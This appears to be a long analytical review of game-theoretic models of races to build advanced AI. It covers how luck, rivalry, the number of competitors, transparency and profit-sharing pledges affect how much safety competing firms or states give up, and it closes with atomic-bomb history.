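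Enmity measures how bad a defeat is relative to a disaster, so it also rises when a government cares less about disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be true of autocracies, since democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. Extending this difference to accidents in research is a guess. If the guess is right, a democracy racing against an autocracy also has more reason to cut its own safety, because a careless rival's victory is more likely to end in disaster, which makes losing to that rival worse.

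### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the 2013 model and shows that it also improves safety by lowering enmity.

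Suppose the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Let *d* measure how a competitor feels about the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A safe win is then worth 1 − τ*d*, and the difference between winning and losing shrinks from η to η(1 − τ). The new enmity is the ratio of the two:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,(1-\tau)}{1-\tau d}$$

If *d* is 0.2 and the winner donates half the prize, enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In a tied race at *m* = 5, safety rises from 0.44 to 0.8. Each competitor's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.54 despite the donation, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

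Luck makes the clause easier to agree on. Without luck, tied rivals drop all safety at any enmity above zero, so only a promise to donate everything would help. At *m* = 5, a promise to donate 61 percent is enough for full safety.

Bova and colleagues study random capabilities without luck. With two firms, a capability spread of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, they find that both firms expect to gain from pledging the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms accept a higher *d* when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. A firm that already knows it is far enough ahead to take every precaution does not gain from the pledge, because it would give up money for no extra safety.

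The agreement requires every competitor to join, so Bova and colleagues have it take effect only once all have signed. They also acknowledge that a winner with very powerful AI might be able to ignore the courts. The clause is harder to apply to states because it assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize, and a state can't easily do that with a military advantage, though it can share profits.

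### A choice between pausing and racing

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that can each pause their work on superintelligence or race towards it. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but a state that races is faster and runs a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. They chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 respondents, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

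A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −*C*. Roussel and colleagues present the possibility that a disaster costs more than winning is worth as a departure from the 2013 model, but the older model already allows it. Only the relative spacing of the three outcomes matters, so their payoffs are equivalent to an enmity of

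$$\eta = \frac{W}{1+C}$$

If *W* is 1 and a disaster costs nine times as much as winning is worth, enmity is simply 0.1.

Whether a state should pause depends on what its rival does. Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let *s* be the safety level of a state that races, which is 0.85 here, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measure how much racing improves its odds. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

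$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)P - 1$$

If the rival races, the state should pause alone when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)P - 1$$

These conditions lead to four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In "Safe Harmony", a disaster would be so harmful that both states pause. In "Preemption", the harm would be small enough that both race. In "Trust", each state wants to do what the other does, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

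The table gives the lowest cost of disaster, as a multiple of the prize, at which pausing is better when *W* is 1. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to *m* = 10, and a σ of 0.2 to *m* = 5.

| State and its rival's choice | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level, rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Level, rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.3, rival pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Ahead by 0.3, rival races | 0 | 0.15 |
| Behind by 0.3, rival pauses | 3.9 | 1.9 |
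| Behind by 0.3, rival races | 17.8 | 4.2 |

When two states are level, doubling σ means that a state is willing to pause alone once the loss from a disaster reaches 2.2 times the value of the prize, instead of 8.9 times. The range of losses at which the states need to trust each other also shrinks, from 1.6–8.9 times the prize to 0.8–2.2 times.

A gap of 0.3 changes this. Extra luck gives a racing laggard a better chance of beating a leader that has paused, so the disaster cost above which the leader pauses alone rises slightly, from just below zero to 0.15 times the prize. Above that level, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard also pauses once a disaster costs 3.9 times the prize, or 1.9 times if σ is 0.2. If a disaster costs as much as the prize, the laggard races at either value of σ, and doubling σ raises the risk of disaster from 2.7 to 4.8 percent because the laggard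 wins more often.

These thresholds depend on luck in who wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

A pause looks more stable when states can only pause or race. If level states could choose any safety level, they would take every precaution at σ = 0.1 only if a disaster cost at least four times the prize, rather than 1.6 times. If it cost twice the prize, neither state would give up a full pause to run a 15 percent risk, but each would gain by running a 5 percent risk, and their safety would eventually fall to 0.6. Roussel and colleagues think governments do face a yes-or-no decision, but a government could also announce a pause and allow exceptions.

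In their formulas, a more dangerous race is also a faster one. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15 percent, a state that was level in the race at σ = 0.1 would pause alone only if the loss from a disaster were at least 21 times the value of the prize. The faster race would leave a state that paused further behind, and this outweighs the greater danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control over AI as costly. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't measure how many times worse than defeat a government considers a disaster, and a pause depends on that number.

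### More than two rivals

Suppose *n* tied rivals have all chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Under the logistic formula, a small cut ε raises a rival's chance of winning by *m* · (1/*n*) · (1 − 1/*n*) · ε. Winning rather than losing is still worth η*s*. The cost of the cut is ε/*n*, since a rival's own risk matters only if it wins. The gain and the cost are equal when

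$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{n}{(n-1)\,m\,\eta}\right)$$

With two rivals, this is 2/(*m*η), as before. As *n* grows, it falls towards 1/(*m*η), so extra rivals can at most halve the level of safety. The table shows the disaster risk at an enmity of 0.9.

| Tied rivals (*n*) | Risk at *m* = 2 | Risk at *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 17% | 67% |
| 5 | 31% | 72% |
| 10 | 38% | 75% |
| Very many | 44% | 78% |

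Adding a third rival increases the risk the most. At *m* = 2, it raises the risk from zero with two tied rivals to 17 percent. Each rival now loses two races out of three, so cutting corners can turn more losses into wins and puts fewer wins at risk. If *m* is at most 1/η, nobody cuts corners, however many rivals there are.

In the 2013 model, where luck plays no part, the number of teams matters more. If teams have no information about capabilities, safety falls towards zero as more teams join. If capabilities are public, a formula from Bova and colleagues gives a risk of 21 percent for two teams, 42 percent for five and 62 percent for ten, at an enmity of 0.9 and a capability spread of 4. The risk rises because the best two teams are more likely to be close in capability when there are more teams.

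Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, in their model, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety when the same total resources are split among more firms. The technology then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

Three economists identify a critical number of firms above which the firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a firm that stays out of the race would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win.

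Extra resources always speed up development, but their effect on safety differs above and below that number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the technology safer, because each firm has something to protect and can afford to spend more on safety. When there are many, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. UChicago Harris describes combining fewer competitors with more support for each as one alternative.

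### When the losers can also cause a disaster

The analysis so far has assumed that only the winner's safety matters. But a competitor may run dangerous tests before anyone knows who will win. During the Space Race, for example, the United States failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. If such tests can harm everyone, the loser's precautions matter too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this with a weight γ between 0.5 and 1. Overall safety is γ times the winner's safety level plus 1 − γ times the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's level counts, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally.

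Sharing the risk encourages competitors to shirk. Suppose tied rivals have an enmity of 1, so that each cares only about its own safe win. At γ = 0.5, a competitor that becomes less safe lowers the value of its own win by only half as much as before, and the rest of the damage falls on its rival. For any enmity, the safety level in a tied race becomes

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{2}{m\eta}\,\big[1-\eta(1-\gamma)\big]\right)$$

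At an enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this level by 0.55, before the cap of 1 is applied. The risk in a tied race rises from 56 to 76 percent at *m* = 5, and from zero to 39 percent at *m* = 2. Even competitors who know nobody's capability lose most of their protection, as their risk rises from 1 percent to about 46 percent with a capability spread of 1.44 and *m* = 5.

For known capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues plot disaster risk against γ at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, with the same spread and enmity. In both cases, the risk falls steadily as the winner's share of responsibility grows. Shirking explains part of this. Also, the loser is usually the weaker competitor, which has cut more corners to keep up, so giving its safety level more weight raises the risk.

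They compare the problem to air pollution, citing work by Todd Sandler. Countries have reduced sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because a country that cuts its sulphur keeps more of the benefit.

The weighted average probably understates the danger. If both competitors choose a safety level of 0.8, the average gives a 20 percent risk of disaster at any γ. But if each runs its own test with an independent 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 percent.

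Accidents by others can also encourage patience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay releasing AI to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated.

### Does the most reckless competitor set the risk?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) goes further and assumes that the least careful competitor alone determines the risk. Each player chooses how powerful its technology becomes. If any player's technology exceeds a critical level, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for the prize under Tullock's formula, and more powerful technology is more likely to win.

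The least careful player sets the risk for everyone, so any other player gains nothing by being more careful and should loosen its limits to match. In any equilibrium without randomising, all players therefore choose the same level of safety, even if some want the prize much more than others. The player that values winning most determines how safe that level can be.

Polborn states in the abstract that additional players make the race less reckless, the opposite of the result for tied rivals above. The results differ because of who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a competitor's extra risk matters to it in just one race out of *n*. If any competitor can, the extra risk matters to it whether it wins or loses, while the extra chance of winning from taking it still shrinks as more players join.

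This doesn't always make additional players helpful. In Polborn's condition for equilibrium, the temptation to loosen limits slightly is proportional to

$$\frac{(n-1)\,\pi}{n\,(n+\pi)}$$

where π is the value of the prize divided by what a loser would suffer in a catastrophe. A third player reduces this temptation only if π is below 1, which corresponds to an enmity below 0.5. If π is 3, three players are more tempted than two. Polborn acknowledges in the body of the paper that two players are the worst case when the prize is relatively small. Additional rivals are therefore reassuring only if the players already fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

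### Not knowing where the danger begins

In Polborn's model, nobody knows the critical level in advance. This kind of uncertainty makes a race more dangerous, unlike luck in who wins.

Suppose two players know that the critical level is 1.5. Both can stop just below it, and neither would go further, since that would make catastrophe certain. Now suppose they know only that it lies between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely. Going from 1 to 1.01 adds a 1 percent risk, which may be worth taking for a better chance of winning. If π is 1 and the exponent in Tullock's formula is 9, so that a technology 10 percent more powerful wins 70 percent of the time, the safest equilibrium is at 1.2. The players then run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe that they would have avoided if they had known the critical level.

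A known critical level stops both players because the risk of an accident jumps there. Doubt about where the level lies makes the risk rise gradually, which weakens that restraint. Making the chance of winning change more gradually with a player's lead has the opposite effect and makes tied rivals safer. A race can have both kinds of uncertainty. In the example, if the exponent is 6 or lower, winning depends enough on luck that both players can stop at 1, the last level they know to be safe.

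Better calculations could make such a race safer by showing where the danger lies, but only if they are reliable. Polborn mentions an early hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated. They had thought one isotope in the fuel, lithium-7, was nearly inert.

### Separating the motives for speed

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes three reasons for a firm to hurry: it wants to beat a rival, it is impatient, since it values profits more if they come sooner, and it doesn't bear all of the danger it creates.

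In Gan's model, three AI laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a disaster at any one of them ruins all three. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. A month of delay usually reduces the total danger because it leaves more time for safety research.

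For each laboratory, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before the laboratory accepts it. With *N* laboratories, this hurdle is

$$N r + \kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. κ measures how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds, so it corresponds to decisiveness. Impatience enters as *Nr* and not *r* because a laboratory that speeds up endangers all *N* laboratories but counts only the harm to itself.

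In the main scenario, impatience adds 0.25 percentage points a month to the hurdle, ignoring the danger to others adds 0.5, and the contest adds 7.5. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories and maximised their joint value, they would accept any delay that reduced the danger by at least 0.25 percentage points a month.

Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. The figure for the contest is therefore how strong the contest must be if the other assumptions are right, not a measurement. As with *m* and η in a tied race, we can infer only the product of κ and π from the laboratories' behaviour, so we can't tell whether they hurry because a lead is decisive or because the prize is large.

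The scenario also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the common rule, the chance falls to 6 percent. Removing the contest first, while laboratories still ignored the danger to others, would lower it to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the full reduction. If laboratories first took full account of the danger, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would contribute only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed.

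The contest explains 65 percent of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share falls to 69 percent if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. How much path uncertainty could improve safety therefore depends partly on how dangerous the technology is, because luck weakens the contest but doesn't make anyone care about the harm to others.

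Even so, luck has a large effect in the main scenario. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If κ is halved, the same lead multiplies them by only about 1.6, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

Adding laboratories, by contrast, raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed stays the same when a laboratory joins. If each new laboratory brings its own danger instead, the contest's part of the hurdle follows the same formula as Polborn's temptation, and in Gan's example it is highest with three laboratories. Laboratories may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories, because a disaster can start in more places.

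UChicago Harris reports that a firm in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can slow its rivals by credibly committing to slow down itself. In Gan's main scenario, slowing down alone helps only a little. If one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three.

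## Races that unfold over time

In the game that Emery-Xu and colleagues solve, competitors choose their safety levels once and learn nothing afterwards. A real race can last for years, during which competitors find out whether their approach works and how fast their rivals are moving, and can change pace in response. Some of what they learn removes the uncertainty that kept them careful. But being able to respond to a rival also gives them reasons for restraint that don't depend on luck.

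### Learning from success and silence

Suppose two laboratories pursue the same approach and think there is a 50 percent chance that it can work. Each laboratory has a 20 percent chance per year of reaching an important intermediate result, such as a working prototype, if the approach can work, and no chance if it can't. A laboratory that reached this result would announce it.

If the approach can work, a year passes without any announcement with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it can't, silence is certain. After one silent year, Bayes' rule gives

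$$P(\text{it can work} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5} \approx 0.39$$

The estimated probability that the technology is feasible falls to 0.21 after three years without an announcement and to 0.10 after five, but a single announcement of success raises it to 1. A laboratory's own chance of a result in the coming year starts at 10 percent, drops to about 4 percent after three years without an announcement, and jumps to 20 percent if its rival succeeds. If funding follows these odds, the race will probably go through a long lull and then a rush.

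Secrecy makes silence less informative. If the rival announces only half of its successes, one silent year lowers the probability to 0.42 instead of 0.39.

An announcement also shows who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Bimpikis and others showing that a competitor that learns it is far behind may give up, but that even a proof of concept can attract more competition. The second effect is one reason for states to hide what they can do.

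Learning that an approach works doesn't make either laboratory less careful, because their shared doubt about it wasn't making them more careful. It raises the chance of a disaster only by making the technology more likely to arrive.

Learning which approach works is more dangerous, for the same reason that reporting dead ends is. Suppose two equally capable rivals choose at random among five approaches, and a prototype reveals the right one while there is still time to switch. Both then adopt it. At *m* = 5 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60 percent.

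### When the race becomes more decisive

Decisiveness can also grow as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to put safety before speed in the early stages, when progress is highly uncertain. They cite the atomic bomb as a case where certainty grew. Their model has no stages, but the formula for tied rivals, *s* = min(1, 2/(*m*η)), shows what would happen if competitors played the game anew as *m* rose from 2 to 10.

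| Decisiveness (*m*) | Safety level at η = 0.9 | Disaster risk at η = 0.9 | Disaster risk at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 44% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.28 | 72% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 78% | 60% |

At an enmity of 0.9, most of the restraint disappears early. If *m* rises steadily from 2 to 10 over a decade, competitors start cutting safety after about three months and have given up half of it after three years. At an enmity of 0.5, they start cutting after two and a half years and have given up half after seven and a half years. Restraint lasts until near the end only if enmity is fairly low or *m* stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly.

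How much the early caution helps depends on whether safety work accumulates. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 78 percent if only the last safety level counts, however careful everyone was at the start. It is about 55 percent if the finished technology's safety is the average of the levels chosen over the decade.

These calculations assume that competitors don't look ahead, and a competitor that does may hurry much sooner. At an enmity of 1, tied rivals at *m* = 10 each expect a payoff of just 0.10. If one of them enters that race with a lead of 0.5 in capability, it expects 0.39 and its rival 0.03. At *m* = 2, the same lead raises the leader's payoff only from 0.50 to 0.64. A lead is worth about twice as much in the decisive race, so a competitor that sees it coming has a reason to cut corners while luck still matters, in order to be ahead when luck no longer does. (If one side does pull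 ahead, the final race is less dangerous than a tied one, with a 58 percent risk instead of 80 percent. The cost is whatever risk it took to get there.)

I therefore find the prediction of early restraint weaker than it first looks. It holds for competitors who are short-sighted, who don't expect decisiveness to rise, or whose early leads won't last.

### Disagreement about how decisive the race is

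Emery-Xu and colleagues leave disagreement about *m* as an extension, but their payoff is enough to work out a simple case. Suppose two tied rivals have an enmity of 0.9 and *m* is 2, so both would be fully safe if they agreed that it was 2. One of them knows that *m* is 2 but thinks its rival believes *m* is 10, so it expects the rival to choose a safety level of 0.22.

Against such a reckless rival, the competitor would win only 17 percent of the time with full safety. Cutting its safety to 0.71 raises its chance of winning to 27 percent and its expected payoff from 0.19 to 0.21. If it is right about the rival, the risk of disaster is 64 percent.

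A competitor may also be wrong about what its rival believes. If both competitors know that *m* is 2 but each thinks the other believes it is 10, both choose 0.71 and the risk is 29 percent. They still endanger each other, even though both understand the race correctly, because neither knows that the other does. Telling each government privately that the outcome is mostly luck would not help. They would have to hear it together or find some other way to make their shared view known to each other.

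Mistakes in the opposite direction are safer. If *m* is 10 and both competitors believe it is 2, they take every precaution. But if only one of them learns the true value, it would cut its safety to 0.82, win 86 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.72, with a 16 percent risk of disaster. It would also have no incentive to correct its rival.

States' beliefs about *m* are hard to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how fast states expect research to progress and how certain they are about the key technical quantities. Certainty seems the better guide, because two laboratories might both expect to finish within a year and still think each is equally likely to win.

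### Restraint without luck

Competitors that can watch and respond to each other can show restraint even without path uncertainty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so neither firm gets ahead by luck. The highest safe level of capability, the safety threshold, rises at a constant rate *g*, which is a fraction of full speed. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

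Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Let α be the rate at which its own progress raises its profit and β the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Firms can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace themselves by moving no faster than safety. If the chance of disaster per year is the same everywhere above the threshold, two values of it separate the possible outcomes:

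$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\,\alpha$$

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, while a firm that slows down for safety advances at half speed. Profits then grow by about 10 percent a year if both firms race and about 5 percent if both slow down. Racing adds about 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms prefer to slow down only if racing would carry at least a 5 percent annual risk of disaster.

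The second value applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. This leader loses 10 points of growth if it slows down, because its own progress halves while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. It slows down only if the risk is above 10 percent.

Below 5 percent, firms that are level with each other race. Above 10 percent, they can pace themselves, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, pacing and racing at all times are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but either will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that expects its rival to race gets 0.345 from racing and 0.340 from slowing down, per unit of its current profit.

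Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the two values would be 2 and 4 percent. (When risk grows with the distance above the threshold, patience helps too, since patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in the race.)

This kind of restraint can last even after everyone knows exactly how to build the technology, when *m* would be very high and uncertainty about the path would restrain nobody. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far above the threshold lets the follower catch up, and the two then advance together. In the logistic model, by contrast, a follower that catches up at *m* = 5 makes the race more dangerous.

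However, pacing has to begin early enough, because existing technology above the threshold remains dangerous even while development is paused. If safety is too far behind, waiting for it to catch up forgoes so much profit and carries so much risk that the firms keep racing. Path uncertainty doesn't predict this point of no return.

### Hidden progress

Firms can pace each other only if they notice when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that develop technology internally and deploy it after a fixed lag. Rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys the technology, which is also when profits and danger begin.

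Both firms pace as long as neither has seen the other go faster, and race forever once one has. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead for the whole length of the lag, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing afterwards. In the middle range of risk, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Applying their condition to the example above, with profits discounted at 15 percent a year, gives the following limits:

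| Annual risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 9% | 14 years |

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a cheater has less time to enjoy its lead before a disaster. When the risk of disaster is below 5 percent, no lag in noticing cheating is short enough to make pacing possible. At 10 percent or more, pacing is possible at any lag. But both firms racing is still an equilibrium in every case, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

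Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see a firm's internal progress would shorten the detection lag. In races played once, such openness can lead close rivals to cut corners. But when competitors can respond to what they see, they learn from the same openness both that they are tied and that any cheating will be noticed. Path uncertainty alone does not explain why the speed of detection would matter.

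### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped, for instance because its researchers have left. It also changes the source of the danger. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. This is the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed at the same level, because the risk of continuing outweighs the growth in profit. Once the firms reach it, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. The more advanced firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and competition can push it further, but only up to this limit.

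The limit depends on how profits respond to a lead. In one example, the firms divide a market according to the logistic formula that elsewhere gives the chance of winning, with a sensitivity γ in place of *m*. With the values used there, the limit is at 1.0 units of technology when γ is 0, 3.5 when it is 1 and 4.7 when it is 2. A market that a small lead doesn't capture therefore restrains firms much as luck does, even though everyone knows who is ahead. If we saw firms become more careful when leads matter less, we couldn't tell whether luck or the market was the reason.

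The speed at which news travels has a clearer effect. Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. While the rival doesn't know, it keeps advancing, which takes profit from the firm that stopped and keeps the danger alive. If the delay is too long, it isn't worth stopping first, and both firms racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With constant risk λ and discount rate *r*, this happens when the average delay is longer than

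$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\,\alpha}$$

In the example with α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and *r* = 0.15, an annual risk of 25 percent gives a limit of five years. If news arrives faster than that, the firms always stop eventually, but each prefers the other to stop first, so they may continue for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

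Doubts about the rival are more harmful. Suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that the other will never stop. Two rational firms might plan to stop at the same time, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If firms learn of each other's decisions sooner, they lose less by waiting, but they also have more reason to stop first and hope that the other follows.

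These two effects can make a moderate improvement in transparency harmful. In the same example, suppose each firm believes there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is rational. If news takes four years on average to arrive, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it takes three years, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, but stopping first is still too risky, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes two years, stopping first is worthwhile when the rival is otherwise likely to hold out, and two rational firms race forever at most 44 percent of the time.

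The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. If a technology remains dangerous after both firms stop, Fudenberg and Koh find that a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race, because firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect. If firms can restart development, the limit no longer holds. The threat to resume could support either an earlier stop or racing past the old limit.

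### Interim profits and timelines

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that can choose only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*.

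When the race happens once, each country accelerates whatever the other does if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. If the inequality is reversed, each country wants to do what the other does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also be extremely dangerous, so cooperation is in each state's interest.

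Path uncertainty enters the RAND model through *x*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *c* is 10. If *x* is 0.3, a country that accelerates alone gains 16 and loses 10, so both accelerate. If luck matters more and *x* is 0.4, it gains only 8, and mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual acceleration remains stable too, because a country whose rival accelerates will lose the 10 anyway and loses nothing more by accelerating too. In the logistic model, by contrast, a competitor's own recklessness adds to the danger whenever it wins, and tied rivals at *m* = 2 have no reckless equilibrium.

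Abraham and colleagues then let the race continue for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI: *C* each if both keep to the baseline, *D* each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If they must commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < C-F$$

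With *x* = 0.3, the expression in square brackets is 6. Restraint must then earn at least 6 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each round, but only 0.67 more if the chance is 10 percent. The condition is easier to meet when AGI is likely to be further away, because the interim returns last longer. But if accelerating alone earns more than restraint in the meantime, which seems plausible for companies selling AI products, the condition can't hold in a prisoner's dilemma at any value of *p*.

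The threat of retaliation makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate forever. If *C* is 2, *D* is 1 and *F* is 4, the first country to accelerate gains 2 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, and it also faces the cost *c*. Restraint is now stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below about 59 percent. Above that, AGI is likely to arrive too soon for the later losses to deter acceleration.

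Countries that expect AGI soon will therefore be less restrained, even if they are just as unsure as before about who will get there first. Path uncertainty doesn't predict this, since *m* concerns who wins and not when. Care early in a race and haste near its end fit both explanations. Separating them would require a case in which expected timelines changed but uncertainty about the winner did not, or one in which profits from ordinary products changed but timelines and uncertainty stayed the same.

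The RAND model also assumes that countries agree about the risks and can detect acceleration. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may do neither, and that the chance of AGI arriving may rise as knowledge accumulates.

Repeated play doesn't always encourage restraint. In the RAND publication *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, even though both would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding repeated rounds, decisive new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology to others.

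## Evidence from races and contests outside AI

According to the models, close rivals should take fewer risks when luck has more influence on who wins. Testing this would require races that differ in how much luck matters but are alike in their stakes and in what rivals know about each other. No such set exists in the historical record. Laboratory contests come closer, although participants risk only their own money. Field studies of scientists and racing drivers show what happens when rivals compete closely, but they don't vary how much luck matters.

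### The atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, ranged from 44 tons to one pound (citing Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Nobody could tell how much an extra investment would improve a country's chances, and American, German and Soviet physicists continued to publish important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had converged enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more, its scientists kept their results secret, and it went ahead with the first test, Trinity, despite Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

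According to Ord, American spending on the atomic bomb rose from $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to about $1.8 billion in the three years after. He explains the earlier hesitation by comparing the decision to an auction in which losing bidders also pay. Governments didn't know whether a bomb would take years or decades, and a government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible.

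This is good evidence that uncertainty delays investment, but how much to invest and how careful to be are different choices. The critical mass for a bomb is also the same in every country, so uncertainty about it was mostly shared doubt about whether and when anyone could build one. Such doubt gives a competitor no reason to be more careful with a bomb that works.

Governments committed to the bomb before they knew the correct critical mass. The low end of the range of estimates came from a memorandum that physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Britain in March 1940, which put the critical mass as low as 0.6 kilograms. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls this a "gross underestimate" based on a conjecture about how easily fast neutrons split uranium-235. The memorandum nevertheless opened the way to nuclear weapons, because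 it made a bomb look feasible.

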